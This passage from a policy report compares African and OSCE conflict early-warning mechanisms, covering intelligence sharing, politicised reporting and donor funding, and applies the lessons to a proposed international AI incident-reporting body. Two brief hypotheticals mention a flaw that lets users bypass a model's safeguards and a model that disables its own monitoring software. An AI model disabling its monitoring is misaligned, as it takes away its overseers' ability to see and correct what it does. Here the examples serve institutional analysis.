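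CEWARN has also faced this weakness, because automated media monitoring became central to its work after 2012. It kept human reporters partly to correct the biases of the news, but the non-governmental organisations that supplied them were concentrated in towns, so the reporters could not add much local information. ACCORD reports that the reporters' main job is now to verify and explain what the software finds. They can correct a misleading story this way, but they have nothing to check when the press ignores an event.

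Media monitoring also reveals little about closed institutions. Journalists seldom attend cabinet meetings or talks between army officers planning a coup, and the coup may already be under way by the time newspapers report the plot. Governments can reduce coverage further by closing newspapers or arresting reporters. Analysts who use open sources don't have to ask a ministry for each fact, but they still depend on how much press freedom the government allows.

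Language is also a problem. The AU's Situation Room described its news software in a pamphlet as working in all African languages, but the continent has well over a thousand, so this is better read as an ambition.

Hutton feared that the Situation Room might become little more than a news-clipping service. Gnanguenon later found that leaders prefer sources such as their embassies and intelligence services to early-warning reports. An analyst who can use only published material will struggle to tell leaders anything new.

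### CISSA, the security services' own committee

The Committee of Intelligence and Security Services of Africa (CISSA) grew out of a plot that media monitoring would have been unlikely to detect. In March 2004, security services from South Africa, Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea cooperated to stop mercenaries from overthrowing Equatorial Guinea's government. African intelligence chiefs met in Luanda the following month and launched CISSA in Abuja on 26 August. The launch came about five months after the plot, whereas CEWS took roughly a decade to become fully operational. Mercenaries threaten whoever is in power, so almost every government had an interest in joining CISSA.

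CISSA had 47 members by 2009. The heads of the member services set its priorities at a yearly meeting before the AU summit. Its secretariat in Addis Ababa does no spying of its own. It asks members for intelligence on an agreed schedule, combines this with open sources and passes on the results.

CISSA's members sent its secretariat little information. Dennis Dlomo, then CISSA's executive secretary, said in 2009 that some services had agreements with each other that made it difficult to submit written reports about one another. Staff visited member countries to ask in person instead, which Dlomo called the most insightful way of sharing. The admission about written reports is credible, because Dlomo had no reason to exaggerate CISSA's failings. The praise for the visits is weaker evidence, because Dlomo was judging CISSA's own solution. Hutton had limited access to CISSA's operations, and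 submissions may have improved since 2009.

CISSA's founders kept it outside the AU. Dlomo told Hutton that it was too early to make CISSA an AU organ, because separation let intelligence officers build confidence without always falling back on their governments' political positions. The disadvantage is that CISSA sets its own agenda and answers only to its member services. A powerful member could also supply intelligence that suited its own interests, and the AU would struggle to check it.

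According to Engel, the AU created an office under the Chairperson of its Commission to reconcile CISSA's intelligence with CEWS's open-source analysis. The office is a sensible place to compare the two, but it gives great influence to the Chairperson, who also decides what to recommend to the Peace and Security Council.

IGAD is building its own separate channel for crime and other cross-border threats, which Eastleigh Voice's *IGAD launches high-level forum to boost regional security cooperation* describes as a way for members to share intelligence. In December 2024, the head of IGAD (2024) was still urging every member to ratify the channel's statute and give its national focal points enough resources and authority. Money was short, but the delay also suggests that governments hesitate to make binding commitments even to fight smuggling, which they all regard as a threat.

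### Why sensitive briefings stay general

The Peace and Security Council has tried to get warnings confidentially. At a retreat in Mombasa in May 2021, its members agreed to meet every month with the AU's commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, partly to hear sensitive early-warning information. Three years later, Amani Africa reported that the Council's "horizon-scanning" briefings seldom included such information.

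Amani Africa notes that the AU had no agreed procedure for sharing warnings about particular countries with the Chairperson and the Council, so an official who wanted to raise a country's problems would have had to do so on their own initiative. The official could also expect the country's government to deny the problems, perhaps with support from its regional organisation.

The audience is another likely reason. Fifteen governments sit on the Council, so an official who described the risk of a coup in one country might be speaking to that country's ambassador or to a neighbouring rival's. Helene Boatner, who worked on the CIA's support for the US mission to the United Nations, advised assuming that anything given to an international organisation will soon be available to all its members. Officials who follow that advice will keep their briefings general. Amani Africa doesn't identify any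 specific warning that officials left out, and secrecy would make one hard to find.

### Why states share intelligence at all

States share secrets mainly when they want the same result. In 2006 American, British and Pakistani services exchanged information and stopped a suspected plot to blow up ten aircraft flying from Britain to the United States. Leonid Shebarshin, a former head of Soviet foreign intelligence whom Hutton cites, thought states' interests rarely coincide, and almost never completely. Even when they do, a government usually wants something in return, some confidence that the secret will be kept, and a say in what happens to it.

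Reciprocity is easiest between two states. If Kenya tells Uganda about raiders gathering near the border, it can expect similar help later and stop sharing if none comes. In a committee of 47, a service that contributes nothing may still receive the others' reports, and no single member can easily penalise it. Services therefore have good reason to save their best information for a few partners, which would also help explain the limited submissions to CISSA. CEWARN largely avoided this problem while it dealt only with border raids, because neighbouring governments needed each other's information.

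A leaked report can expose an informant. If it mentions something that only four people knew, its subject may work out which of the four is the source. Michael Herman, a British scholar of intelligence, found that the closest cooperation depends on individuals who have worked together for years. An international body with changing staff and dozens of members can't easily recreate such relationships. Herman recommended that international bodies work mainly with finished assessments and leave the raw material to national services. A service could then say that part of an army was likely to mutiny without disclosing who had told it.

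Control over onward use means the recipient needs the sender's agreement to pass information on or lower its secrecy grade. For example, when the European Commission (2001) adopted new security rules, classified information it had received from outsiders kept its original grade unless the author agreed to lower it.

That control encourages governments to share, but it can also stop a warning. A secretariat might learn from one member that a second member is about to be attacked, and need the first member's permission to warn the second. An AI reporting body would face the same problem if a government told it about a flaw that let users bypass a model's safeguards. The government would have a good reason to restrict the details, since any member that received them could exploit the flaw, but other members would remain exposed until it consented.

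### Depending on states or working without them

Information from states can be far better than anything in the press, as the coup plot in Equatorial Guinea shows. But governments choose what to send, and they have least reason to send evidence about themselves. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar quoted by Hutton, concluded that when international organisations cannot gather their own intelligence, the intelligence they receive from states serves national interests, which sometimes happen to match those of international security.

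Open sources are a better foundation than official reports because they let analysts notice when a government is silent. If newspapers report thirty deaths in a district and the national unit sends nothing, CEWARN can ask why. If it had only official reports, the month would look peaceful. State information can then fill gaps, and analysts can test some of it against what they already know. Open sources work only where somebody is reporting, so they are least reliable in remote areas and under governments that silence the press.

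The European Union's conflict early-warning system monitors only non-EU countries, so it avoids the problem of members withholding evidence about themselves. According to the Council of the EU, it came into full use for all of those countries in September 2014. If an AI reporting body also monitored only non-members, it would not cover the countries whose companies build the strongest models, unless those countries stayed outside it.

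An AI body would also get less from open sources than the African mechanisms do, because a failure inside a laboratory, unlike a cattle raid, seldom has outside witnesses. It would need governments to report such failures, so it would have to offer them some control over who sees the details, even though this could delay a warning.

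## How did reports become politicised?

Governments that do share information can still influence what an international body writes, discredit it afterwards, or steer attention to another country. Suppose a monitor reports that police fired on a crowd. The body might delete the word "police" to stay on good terms with the ministry. If it publishes the report unchanged, the ministry might dismiss an accurate account as the work of foreign enemies. The body might also report shootings in one country but ignore similar ones next door, which makes its coverage unfair even if every report is true.

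People use "politicisation" to describe pressure on monitors, inaccurate reports and unfair coverage, but each problem needs a different remedy. Monitors need protection from pressure, reports need evidence that outsiders can check, and the body needs a rule about which cases it takes up.

### CEWARN's government-approved reporters

The vetting of CEWARN's reporters put them under pressure before they wrote anything. CEWARN set technical standards for the organisations that supplied the reporters, but governments had a say in choosing these organisations because they would not have trusted the data otherwise. ACCORD found that negotiating the selection with governments put outspoken groups at a disadvantage and forced CEWARN to compromise on competence. Civil-society representatives said that reporters censored themselves because of both the vetting and strict national laws on civic groups.

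Self-censorship is hard to prove because reports don't show what their writers left out. ACCORD's evidence comes from interviews, not from comparing what reporters knew with what they filed. Vetting also had a legitimate purpose, since earlier studies had found biased reporting among the field monitors whom these reporters replaced. But the governments that approved the reporters' employers were also among the likely subjects of their reports.

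Pressure can also stop a finished warning from being passed on. CEWARN's director passes serious warnings to the head of IGAD's peace and security division and to the Executive Secretary, who may then decide to inform governments. ACCORD's interviewees wanted standard procedures for this, partly so that politically inconvenient warnings would get through.

Michael Aeby, who also wrote the ACCORD study, compares the AU, ECOWAS and IGAD in *High Expectations* (South African Institute of International Affairs). He argues that civil society can fulfil its promise only by running its own warning systems alongside the official ones, as it does in West Africa. An independent system can report what a vetted reporter leaves out, but it has to raise its own money and cannot make a ministry respond.

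### ECOWAS: "early warning is not early condemnation"

In PSC Report's interview *ECOWAS reinforces early warning frameworks amid integrated security threats*, Onyinye Onwuka, acting director of ECOWAS's Early Warning Directorate, says governments sometimes hear a warning as criticism and become defensive. Her standard reply is that "early warning is not early condemnation". At regional meetings, officials push back when somebody describes problems in their country, and ECOWAS is trying to persuade them that prevention is a shared task.

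Onwuka has long experience of these reactions but gives no example of a report that came under attack. The director of a warning system also has reason to attribute objections to defensiveness, when some may be about errors. The slogan fits some warnings better than others. A government can accept a warning about drought without embarrassment, but a warning that its police are likely to attack opposition voters does condemn it, however politely the analyst phrases it.

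### Uneven attention

Sow and Li (2025), in *Reforming ECOWAS*, argue that a perception of double standards has eroded ECOWAS's authority since 2020. Its members' rule of zero tolerance for unconstitutional changes of government helped them act quickly against Yahya Jammeh in The Gambia, but Sow and Li find that ECOWAS has applied the rule inconsistently. They argue that the departure of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger highlighted the problem. They recommend that heads of state vote formally on questions of democracy instead of deciding by consensus, and publish any reservations, so that outsiders can see which leaders protected others.

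In Europe, governments built some of the unevenness into the mandate of the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities. During the 1992 negotiations, the United Kingdom and Turkey, which both faced violent conflicts at home, insisted that the High Commissioner stay out of minority disputes involving organised terrorism. Other states objected that this unfairly linked minorities with terrorism, but the exclusion went into the mandate. According to Kemp's *Quiet Diplomacy in Action*, it helps explain why the first High Commissioner, the former Dutch foreign minister Max van der Stoel, never took up the Basque, Kurdish or Northern Ireland disputes.

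In 1996 van der Stoel was working in ten of the OSCE's 54 states. He said he chose them because they faced especially difficult minority questions and he hoped his office could help. Kemp adds that van der Stoel may have taken on only cases where he had some leverage. Of the 19 countries and territories that Kemp's book covers, only Greece and Turkey had no communist past. Van der Stoel commented publicly on minority questions in both, but Kemp describes these remarks as a way to avoid formal involvement.

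Much of this pattern reflects need, because the wars that led governments to create the post followed the collapse of communism. But need doesn't explain the absence of Northern Ireland. Governments also pressed for attention to minorities in other countries. Astrid Thors, a later High Commissioner, observed that countries unwilling to discuss their own minorities took great interest in their kin abroad.

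An AI body that worked only where it had leverage would have a similar bias. It would examine developers in smaller countries closely and leave the United States and China, which have the strongest models, largely alone.

### The High Commissioner's quiet diplomacy

The High Commissioner can visit any OSCE state without the consent of its government or of the other members. Between 1993 and 2001 van der Stoel developed a routine that kept his findings private at first and opened them up in stages:

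1. He told the foreign minister that he was coming and then set his own programme. He usually met minority representatives without government officials in the room.
2. Afterwards he sent a confidential report to the OSCE's Chair, a post that passes to a different country's foreign minister each year. He also wrote to the host country's foreign minister with specific recommendations.
3. The minister usually replied.
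4. Van der Stoel shared both letters with the Permanent Council, where all the member states sit.
5. Often months later, the letters became public.

Van der Stoel departed from this routine when publicity was more useful. In July 1993, two Estonian city councils dominated by Russian speakers called a referendum on territorial autonomy. He shuttled between them and the government, then published a list of the assurances each side had given him orally, so everyone had a written text to refer to.

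Kemp credits this approach with policy changes, including revisions to language laws in Slovakia, Latvia and Estonia. The book is well informed but sympathetic to the High Commissioner, since Kemp wrote it with his cooperation. All three countries also wanted to join the European Union, which studied van der Stoel's assessments carefully. His criticism of Slovakia's treatment of minorities helped keep Slovakia out of the first group of candidates in 1997. Van der Stoel was discreet, but governments knew that ignoring him could hurt their chances of joining.

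The mandate also allows a formal early warning, which goes on the agenda of the member states' next meeting. Van der Stoel saw having to issue one as a sign of failure, and feared that raising the alarm too publicly could make violence more likely. The OSCE lists only two early warnings, in 1999 and 2010.

In his formal warning on 12 May 1999, van der Stoel told the Permanent Council that refugees from Kosovo had increased Macedonia's population by more than 10% within a few weeks. He praised the government's determination to keep the country stable, rather than accusing it, and warned that it could fail without more outside help (OSCE, 1999). He wanted other states to take in refugees faster and give more money to the UN refugee agency. Many refugees soon went home, which eased the danger, so the case provides little evidence of whether a formal warning can change what governments do.

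The 2010 warning, about Kyrgyzstan, was a harder test. Machl (2010), in *Early warning — no action?*, gives the sequence:

- Since 1998 a monitoring network in the south had sent monthly confidential reports to the High Commissioner and the Kyrgyz government.
- In November 2009 Knut Vollebaek, by then High Commissioner, reported confidentially to the OSCE's Chair that relations between ethnic groups were worsening at an alarming pace.
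- In April 2010 an uprising removed the president, and a crowd attacked Meskhetian Turks in the village of Maevka. Vollebaek visited and decided that a confidential report was no longer enough.
- On 6 May he told the Permanent Council that rising nationalism could threaten peace between ethnic groups. Some states thought his language too strong.
- On the night of 10 June, fighting broke out between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in the southern city of Osh. Vollebaek issued the formal warning on the morning of 12 June.

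The violence killed more than 400 people, according to OSCE (2015). The OSCE's Chair called an emergency meeting within two days, but member states took until 22 July to approve a police advisory group of 52. Machl worked for Vollebaek and wrote partly to answer criticism of the warning's timing, but the dates support the main point. The formal warning came after the killing had started, and the states that heard the May speech did little in response.

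### The monitors who published every day

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine relied on publicity. The member states created it in March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Ceasefire agreements reached in Minsk in September 2014 and February 2015 tasked it with checking whether Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists had stopped shooting. *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions* (Wittkowsky, 2022) describes a mission of more than 700 international staff, most of them in teams working on both sides of the front line.

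The mission published counts of what its monitors saw and heard. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 455 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine* (2021) quotes a typical entry. On 26 October 2021, monitors recorded 435 ceasefire violations in Donetsk region, including 86 explosions, and 20 in Luhansk region. They listed 15 of the explosions as impacts, 27 as airbursts and 44 as undetermined.

The mission also reported what its monitors had been unable to see. In a daily report from May 2017, it recorded fewer violations in Luhansk than the day before, but noted that restrictions following a fatal incident in April were still limiting its observations (OSCE, 2017). Readers could therefore see that a lower count might not mean a quieter day. The mission also reported when separatists turned a patrol away.

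Both sides attacked the mission. Ukrainian soldiers, foreign journalists and internet users accused it of overlooking Russian violations, and a "blind observers" meme spread online. Euromaidan Press' *If someone hates OSCE monitors more than Ukrainians do* (2015) said the reporting had become more objective after monitors examined shell craters near Mariupol and concluded that most of the shells had come from the east. That finding supported Ukraine's account, so neither the praise nor the earlier abuse is good evidence of whether the mission was impartial.

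On the other side, the separatist leader Denis Pushilin objected to the monitors' reports. VOA thought this was probably because the monitors had described military-type vehicles moving towards and from the Russian border and named a separatist fighter who denied them access. VOA also noted that they carefully recorded violations by both sides.

Over eight years the mission carried out some 18,000 patrols and issued nearly 2,500 daily reports, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (*OSCE PA's Cederfelt and Montella express regret over lack of mandate extension*, 2022). It also supported local ceasefires that let crews repair damaged infrastructure. But the wider ceasefire never fully held, and the mission could not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

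Extending the mission required the agreement of all 57 OSCE states, and on 31 March 2022 Russia objected. By then the war had halted the mission's work, and its international staff had been evacuated. The need for consensus would have left a confidential mission just as vulnerable, so the closure can't be attributed to publishing reports. Consensus also affects the High Commissioner. In 1999 member states could not agree on a successor to van der Stoel and asked him to stay another year, but the office continued.

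### Should reports be confidential or public?

Van der Stoel found that politicians and minority leaders spoke more freely when they knew he would not quote them. They could also consider a compromise without appearing to surrender in public. When he did speak publicly, each side tended to use his words against the other.

Confidentiality also helps with access. Governments almost always cooperated with van der Stoel's visits, although he did not need their permission, while the Ukraine mission often faced restrictions on its movement. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the monitors were working in a war, where armed men had reasons to keep them away from weapons whether or not they published. The monitors still worked on both sides of the front line for eight years. Publishing did not end their access, perhaps because they mostly needed to see craters and vehicles and did not depend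 on people confiding in them.

The main objection to confidentiality is that a government can suppress a report that nobody else has seen. Van der Stoel himself feared that his recommendations would be ignored. CEWARN's country analyses are confidential, and outsiders cannot tell which ones led to action. Without public pressure, a government can also wait for the official who wrote the report to leave the post.

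Van der Stoel responded by delaying publication of his letters. This gave a minister time to change course quietly, knowing that the other OSCE governments would soon read the letter and that the public probably would later. Kemp reports that governments found recommendations much harder to dismiss once all the other member states had seen them. The arrangement was weak because the High Commissioner and the Permanent Council decided when to publish, and no fixed deadline ensured the release of a letter that a powerful state wanted to keep secret.

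Publicity does not guarantee action either. Vollebaek's speech in May 2010 warned every OSCE government of the danger in Kyrgyzstan about five weeks before the killings in Osh, but it changed little. Van der Stoel had done better in Slovakia and the Baltic states, where the prospect of joining the EU gave governments a reason to listen. Kyrgyzstan had no such prospect, and the difference suggests that outside leverage mattered more than whether a report was secret.

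### Which safeguards worked?

A right of reply has the best evidence behind it. Under van der Stoel's routine, the foreign minister could answer van der Stoel's letter but not edit it, and other governments read both the letter and the reply. A minister who thought van der Stoel had made a mistake could say so on the record, which was more useful than an angry press statement. CEWARN gave governments influence much earlier, when they approved the reporters' employers, and readers could not see what that influence had changed. Van der Stoel's routine still favoured governments, because minorities received no formal recommendations of their own and had no equivalent chance to reply.

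Using several sources makes a report harder to dismiss. Onwuka's directorate compares field monitors' reports with national reports, social media and Africa Media Monitor, which draws on more than 1,000 online sources. Onwuka calls this comparison the key to credible analysis, though governments still take offence. Since the three Sahel states left, ECOWAS has had fewer official sources to compare and relies more on civil society, research institutes and the AU for information from those countries.

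The evidence from the OSCE is firmer. In 1998 and 1999, van der Stoel's office joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and the European Commission on visits to Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia, so governments could not treat their shared advice as one man's opinion. In July 1999 Latvia's president sent a disputed language law back to parliament, and van der Stoel welcomed the version that passed in December. Because the prospect of membership also gave the EU influence over Latvia, it is impossible to say how much the joint advice contributed.

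Fixed methods make it harder to accuse analysts of inventing a standard for one country. The Ukraine mission used the same categories every day on both sides of the line. Van der Stoel judged governments by commitments they had already accepted, which Kemp says protected him from accusations of arbitrariness. Critics in Latvia and Estonia still accused him of bias, some calling him a puppet of the state and others the agent of a foreign power. The AU is now trying fixed methods with civil-society groups that report early warnings. According to *Opening remarks* (Nkeshimana, 2026), experts met in Nairobi in July to validate common guidelines for these groups. It is too soon to know whether the guidelines will protect the groups from pressure.

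Separating facts from blame has had more mixed results. The Ukraine mission usually reported what its monitors had observed and left readers to draw conclusions. In Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE monitors confirm deaths of 2 civilians in Donbas over week* (2018), the mission's deputy head, Alexander Hug, gave the number of violations and civilian deaths. When asked, in effect, who was responsible, he blamed those who did not honour their obligations. This restraint made it easier for the mission to work with both sides, and Pushilin's anger at the more specific reports suggests that naming people could put that cooperation at risk. But the restraint also added to the complaint that the monitors were blind.

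An AI reporting body could separate findings of fact from judgments of fault. It could report, for example, that a model had disabled its monitoring software on a certain date, and leave regulators or courts to decide whether the developer had been negligent. Developers and their governments would have less reason to fight the report, but people harmed by the model might see the separation as a way of protecting the developer.

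## What did dependence on donors do?

Funding gives outsiders another way to influence a warning mechanism. Member states normally fund an organisation through mandatory payments called assessed contributions, but both CEWARN and the AU's Continental Early Warning System (CEWS) depended on foreign donors for much of their work. African officials tend to worry that donors will read or influence the reports, but the better-documented harm is interruption. In 2014 and 2015, CEWARN lost its field data in four countries for months at a time.

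### American money and CEWARN's accounts

The fullest account is Reynolds and Wepundi's *A Performance Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Sustainability* (2016), which studies IGAD programmes funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). They consulted 106 people in five countries between August and October 2015. USAID commissioned the study, but it criticises the agency as well as IGAD. Reynolds and Wepundi relied mainly on interviews because IGAD's offices did not answer most of their written requests for budgets and progress data.

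USAID gave CEWARN $5,269,560 under a grant that ran from September 2006 to December 2015, an average of about $570,000 a year. The field monitors in the border clusters cost slightly more, at $600,000 a year. Member states' contributions went first to salaries, administration and travel, which left little for operations, so foreign donors paid for most of the daily work.

CEWARN had to account to donors for its spending before it could continue that work. By August 2015 it had received only $500,000 of a $1.6 million USAID award, according to its staff. USAID wanted to see how CEWARN had spent earlier money, and CEWARN in turn had to wait for financial reports from the national units. The money also passed through IGAD, so when IGAD's drought programme was late with its accounts, CEWARN's funds stopped too.

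USAID was also slow. CEWARN's director met its officials more than 15 times between September 2013 and June 2014, but they did not give approval until January 2015.

The Rapid Response Fund, which paid for efforts to calm disputes, received no new money after 2012. CEWARN had not accounted for past spending to the donors' satisfaction. Each national unit could hold about $10,000 for emergencies, and CEWARN's director could approve its use by email. But units had trouble getting the money replaced, and getting money from the main fund took months even in the fastest case the evaluators heard of.

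Police and soldiers could respond to violence at once because governments already paid them, but the delays left civil-society groups that might have negotiated a settlement without a quick source of money. Reynolds and Wepundi concluded that this tilted responses towards armed force.

### How data collection stopped

After member states widened CEWARN's scope in 2012, its staff redesigned how it gathered information. They planned to replace individually contracted field monitors with civil-society organisations, and to use at least five research institutes in each country instead of one. CEWARN ended the old arrangement before the new one was ready. It had used up the money for the old network and, because of its accounting problems, could not get enough for the replacement.

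The monitors' contracts lapsed. By the time of the interviews, the Ethiopian monitors had collected no data for four to five months, and those in Kenya, South Sudan and Uganda for almost a year. Analysts in Addis Ababa no longer received the weekly reports that showed them what a normal month looked like. Local peace committees, which had relied on the monitors for information and guidance, also became less active.

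Some national work continued. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) paid for Kenya's own peace monitors in areas CEWARN did not cover. Ethiopia's unit later told the evaluators that it also had monitors, supported by other donors and the government. The interruption was therefore worst at the regional level, where CEWARN was supposed to compare events on both sides of a border.

Donors had encouraged the redesign. They were reluctant to keep paying the monitors because they thought civil-society organisations would be cheaper and were too little involved in the old system. Reynolds and Wepundi disagreed on both points. Five of CEWARN's seven monitors in Uganda already worked for such organisations, and a whole organisation would also need money and training. Later events supported their view on cost, since the new organisations expected payment that CEWARN could not afford.

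USAID's own programmes also conflicted. One was about to finish training more than 500 monitors for Uganda's national unit while CEWARN was telling the unit that it no longer needed monitors. Some USAID staff supported CEWARN's change.

### Who was responsible for the gap?

IGAD, CEWARN and five national units, whose replies are in the evaluation's annexes, disagreed about why the old system ended. Kenya's unit wrote that the redesign seemed to be a response to "shrinking donor support" rather than to any outright failure of the old system. It also accused CEWARN of being too ready to abandon a working system because donors wanted a change.

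CEWARN replied that the member states had decided on the expansion. A committee of their most senior officials had approved it after consultations that CEWARN said had reached more than 5,000 people. CEWARN also said that monitors had found the old software difficult and that a wider range of conflicts required more expertise. In its view, it mainly lacked predictable funding.

CEWARN also objected that the evaluators had interviewed many former monitors, who had lost their contracts, but none of the technical staff building the new system. The complaint is reasonable, but former monitors were not the only critics. The evaluators classified 71 of the 79 comments about the redesign as negative, including 16 of 19 from government agencies and 12 of 13 from IGAD's own agencies. The sample was not random and the evaluators sorted the comments themselves, so the counts are evidence of widespread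 doubt but not a measure of opinion across the region.

In March 2016, CEWARN met the heads of the national units and reported that they all supported the new system and wanted it finished quickly. They agreed to try it first in Somalia, Sudan and Uganda. Officials may have been more polite to CEWARN, which helped fund their units, than to outside evaluators. But the units' replies also show that the evaluators were sometimes too harsh. Uganda's unit called the conclusion that the regional system had stalled "far-fetched". Djibouti's unit said the evaluators had arrived without notice in August, when its staff were on leave, and had missed its work that year.

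The Kenyan and CEWARN explanations can both be largely right. Governments wanted CEWARN to cover more kinds of conflict, and donors wanted to stop paying individual monitors. Nobody had secured the money to keep the old network running until the new one worked. Reynolds and Wepundi compared early warning to a fire department, which has some fixed costs even when there are few fires, and recommended that donors commit money for several years at a time.

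The donor's foreign policy may also have affected which countries received attention. Sudan belonged to CEWARN, but the evaluators did not visit it or assess its national unit. In its reply, CEWARN assumed that this was because of USAID policy on Sudan. The evaluation contains no sign that USAID changed or suppressed an alert.

### Were unpaid dues a sign of indifference?

IGAD's member governments were also unreliable funders. Their ministers were supposed to set annual contributions at ordinary council meetings, but held none in the years before the evaluation. Instead, ministers and heads of state held more than 60 extraordinary meetings on crises such as the war in South Sudan. Contributions arrived irregularly, and IGAD's agencies sometimes got their budgets near the end of the year they were supposed to cover.

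Reynolds and Wepundi nevertheless thought that late dues were a poor measure of commitment. Governments paid the police, soldiers and local officials who responded to warnings, and these costs did not appear in IGAD's budget. Several governments had adopted CEWARN's methods at home. Kenya extended them to election violence and eventually to almost the whole country. In 2012 it turned its unit into a full government directorate. The evaluators suggested that some states preferred to "pay as you go" for services they valued over paying annual dues.

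The evidence for this is incomplete because IGAD did not give the evaluators figures for what each member had paid, and officials were reluctant to discuss arrears. But the spending on police and the Kenyan expansion are hard to explain if governments saw no value in early warning.

A government that supports a national system may not support a regional one. Kenya kept its formal reports on election violence inside the country, so the neighbours who might have helped did not receive them through CEWARN. A government that pays for its own system decides who sees the results, whereas its dues to a regional system also pay for outsiders to examine that government. Similarly, a state could run a good national register of AI incidents and still leave an international reporting body short of money and information.

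Punishing late payers is difficult in a small organisation. The AU can withhold voting and speaking rights from members that do not pay their dues. Reynolds and Wepundi thought doing the same in IGAD would backfire, because its few members include governments whose agreement is essential to any regional solution. If Ethiopia lost its vote over unpaid dues, IGAD would find it harder to settle a dispute on Ethiopia's border.

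### The African Union's donors and the missing unit

The AU's early-warning system had a wider group of supporters. According to Engel, UNDP was the main provider of seconded staff. Donors that paid for infrastructure included the European Union, USAID, Germany's development agency GIZ, Denmark and Japan. GIZ also supported the analysts' training and methods, and had financed the data-collection software that CEWARN and ECOWARN used.

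This support did not necessarily give donors control. Engel reports that the AU's peace and security department decided what it needed and specified it in detail before donors funded it. As a long-standing adviser to the department, Engel may have been less alert to quieter forms of influence, such as officials asking only for what they expected donors to approve. The practical problems are clearer. Donors did not always coordinate, and the AU sometimes struggled to spend what they gave.

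Then the AU removed the unit that all these donors had helped to build. As part of a wider reform, it merged its peace and security department with its political affairs department in 2021. A consulting firm had designed the structure of the new department. The AU rejected the firm's first draft in July 2019 because of obvious flaws, but the second draft left out CEWS, the AU's border programme and two other units. After the merger, three regional desks with five analysts each took over early warning. They also had to help manage current crises, which left very little time to study conflicts that had not yet begun.

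Engel attributes the omission to a mistake or poor understanding of how the system worked, and does not suggest that donors had withdrawn; they were still providing support in 2022. The case is therefore weak evidence that donor dependence destroys institutions, but it shows that foreign money could not protect the unit from a decision inside the AU. Member states might have defended the unit more strongly if they had paid for more of it, although nobody has shown that this would have made a difference.

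The omission also affected the regional systems. The Institute for Security Studies reports that staffing delays and unclear responsibilities disrupted the flow of information from them. In 2023 a delegation from ECOWARN visited the AU Commission to ask how the new arrangement was supposed to work, but little changed afterwards. The institute has called for the AU to restore prevention and early warning, arguing that the merged department is designed mainly to react to crises. In August 2026, five years after the CEWS unit had disappeared from the organisation chart, the AU Peace and Security Council reaffirmed the "central role" of CEWS.

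### An import levy and a budget by consensus

ECOWAS has a more regular source of income. Under a 1996 protocol, its members charge a 0.5% levy on goods imported from outside the region and pass the proceeds to the organisation. If a trader in Ghana imports a $20,000 car from Japan, for example, $100 should go to ECOWAS. Income rises with trade, and governments do not have to find the money in their national budgets every year.

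The levy still depends on governments, because national customs officers collect it and finance ministries can withhold the proceeds, as some have done. The AU agreed on a similar levy of 0.2% in 2016, but many members never applied it. ECOWAS also lost three contributors when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left in January 2025. Two months later, they introduced their own 0.5% import levy to finance their new alliance.

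A secure income doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. ECOWAS already had its levy when the 2013 evaluation found a significant gap between ECOWARN's alerts and any response. ECOWAS also still received donor support, including GIZ's payment for the software. The levy's main advantage is that one donor's change of policy is less likely to halt the whole organisation.

Assessed contributions can also fail if every member must approve the budget. The OSCE works by consensus, so any of its 57 states can hold up the whole organisation's budget. Members did not approve the 2021 budget until that August and did not agree on one for 2022, 2023 or 2024, with Russia among the states that withheld consent. The OSCE had to operate on monthly allotments based on the 2021 budget while prices rose. The High Commissioner on National Minorities depends on the same budget, so a state that dislikes the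 High Commissioner's work can restrict the office's funding without challenging its findings.

Voluntary contributions can sometimes get round such a veto. In 2022 Russia blocked the renewal of the OSCE's project office in Ukraine, which was separate from the monitoring mission that had closed that spring. Other members then funded a replacement programme through voluntary contributions, which did not need Russia's approval. But the programme lasts only as long as they are willing to pay.

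### The loss of American aid

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid and began cancelling programmes. USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025, and the State Department took over those that remained. Organisations that had spent years learning to meet USAID's accounting rules could no longer rely on it for funding.

CEWARN listed "declining and constrained funding" for conflict prevention among its main concerns when its technical committee met in Kenya in December 2025. The committee was also planning how to support early warning in five member states due to hold elections. CEWARN did not blame a particular donor, and the American grant that Reynolds and Wepundi examined had ended ten years earlier. The closure of USAID probably made money scarcer for the whole field, but it is unclear how much CEWARN lost.

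IGAD has since turned to its own members for support. In September 2026 its executive secretary, Workneh Gebeyehu, told a meeting of ministers that the organisation's future depended on their sustained political and financial commitment, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). He thanked them for their contributions and asked them to take more ownership of the organisation.

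## Where does the comparison with AI fail, and what do other reporting systems add?

Conflict early warning differs from AI incident reporting in four ways that affect whether governments will cooperate. Conflict warnings often concern a government's own conduct, outsiders can usually see the violence, most member states have some violence to report, and the violence tends to build up over weeks or months. Little of this is true of AI incidents. Some of these differences should make governments more willing to take part in AI incident reporting, and others less.

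### Four differences that affect consent

An AI report would usually be about a company, which makes it easier for a government to consent to reporting, because it can pass on a developer's failure without admitting to one of its own. CEWARN's history supports this, since its members shared information about cattle raiders, who were private citizens, years before they let it examine how they governed. The advantage shrinks when a government treats a developer as a national champion, or when its own officials approved the model or use it in the armed forces. Companies can also withhold information, often because they fear lawsuits.

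Secrecy makes a government's consent both harder to get and more necessary. Failures inside a laboratory seldom have outside witnesses, and a government that can keep an event secret has less to gain by reporting it. Without that government's help, an international body would probably never learn of the event unless a victim outside the laboratory spoke up.

The largest obstacle is that few states have frontier developers. CEWARN's members traded information because raiders crossed the borders in both directions. Most members of an AI body would have no frontier developer, so they would receive warnings about American and Chinese models and have few to offer in return. The United States and China are also rivals, and a detailed incident report could show a competitor what a model can do. The one advantage of having so few such states is that a useful agreement would need only a few governments.

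A flawed AI model can be in use in every member state at once, so governments would have to let the secretariat send some warnings before ministers had read them, which many would dislike. But every member would want to receive alerts quickly, even if it was reluctant to send them. A government can often ignore a distant border war, but not a fault in software that its own hospitals and banks use.

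Governments have already built reporting systems for similar conditions. Infectious disease rules deal with hidden events that spread fast, nuclear reporting includes rival or enemy states, and aviation reporting is largely about companies and their products.

### Health: a 24-hour duty and the right to ask

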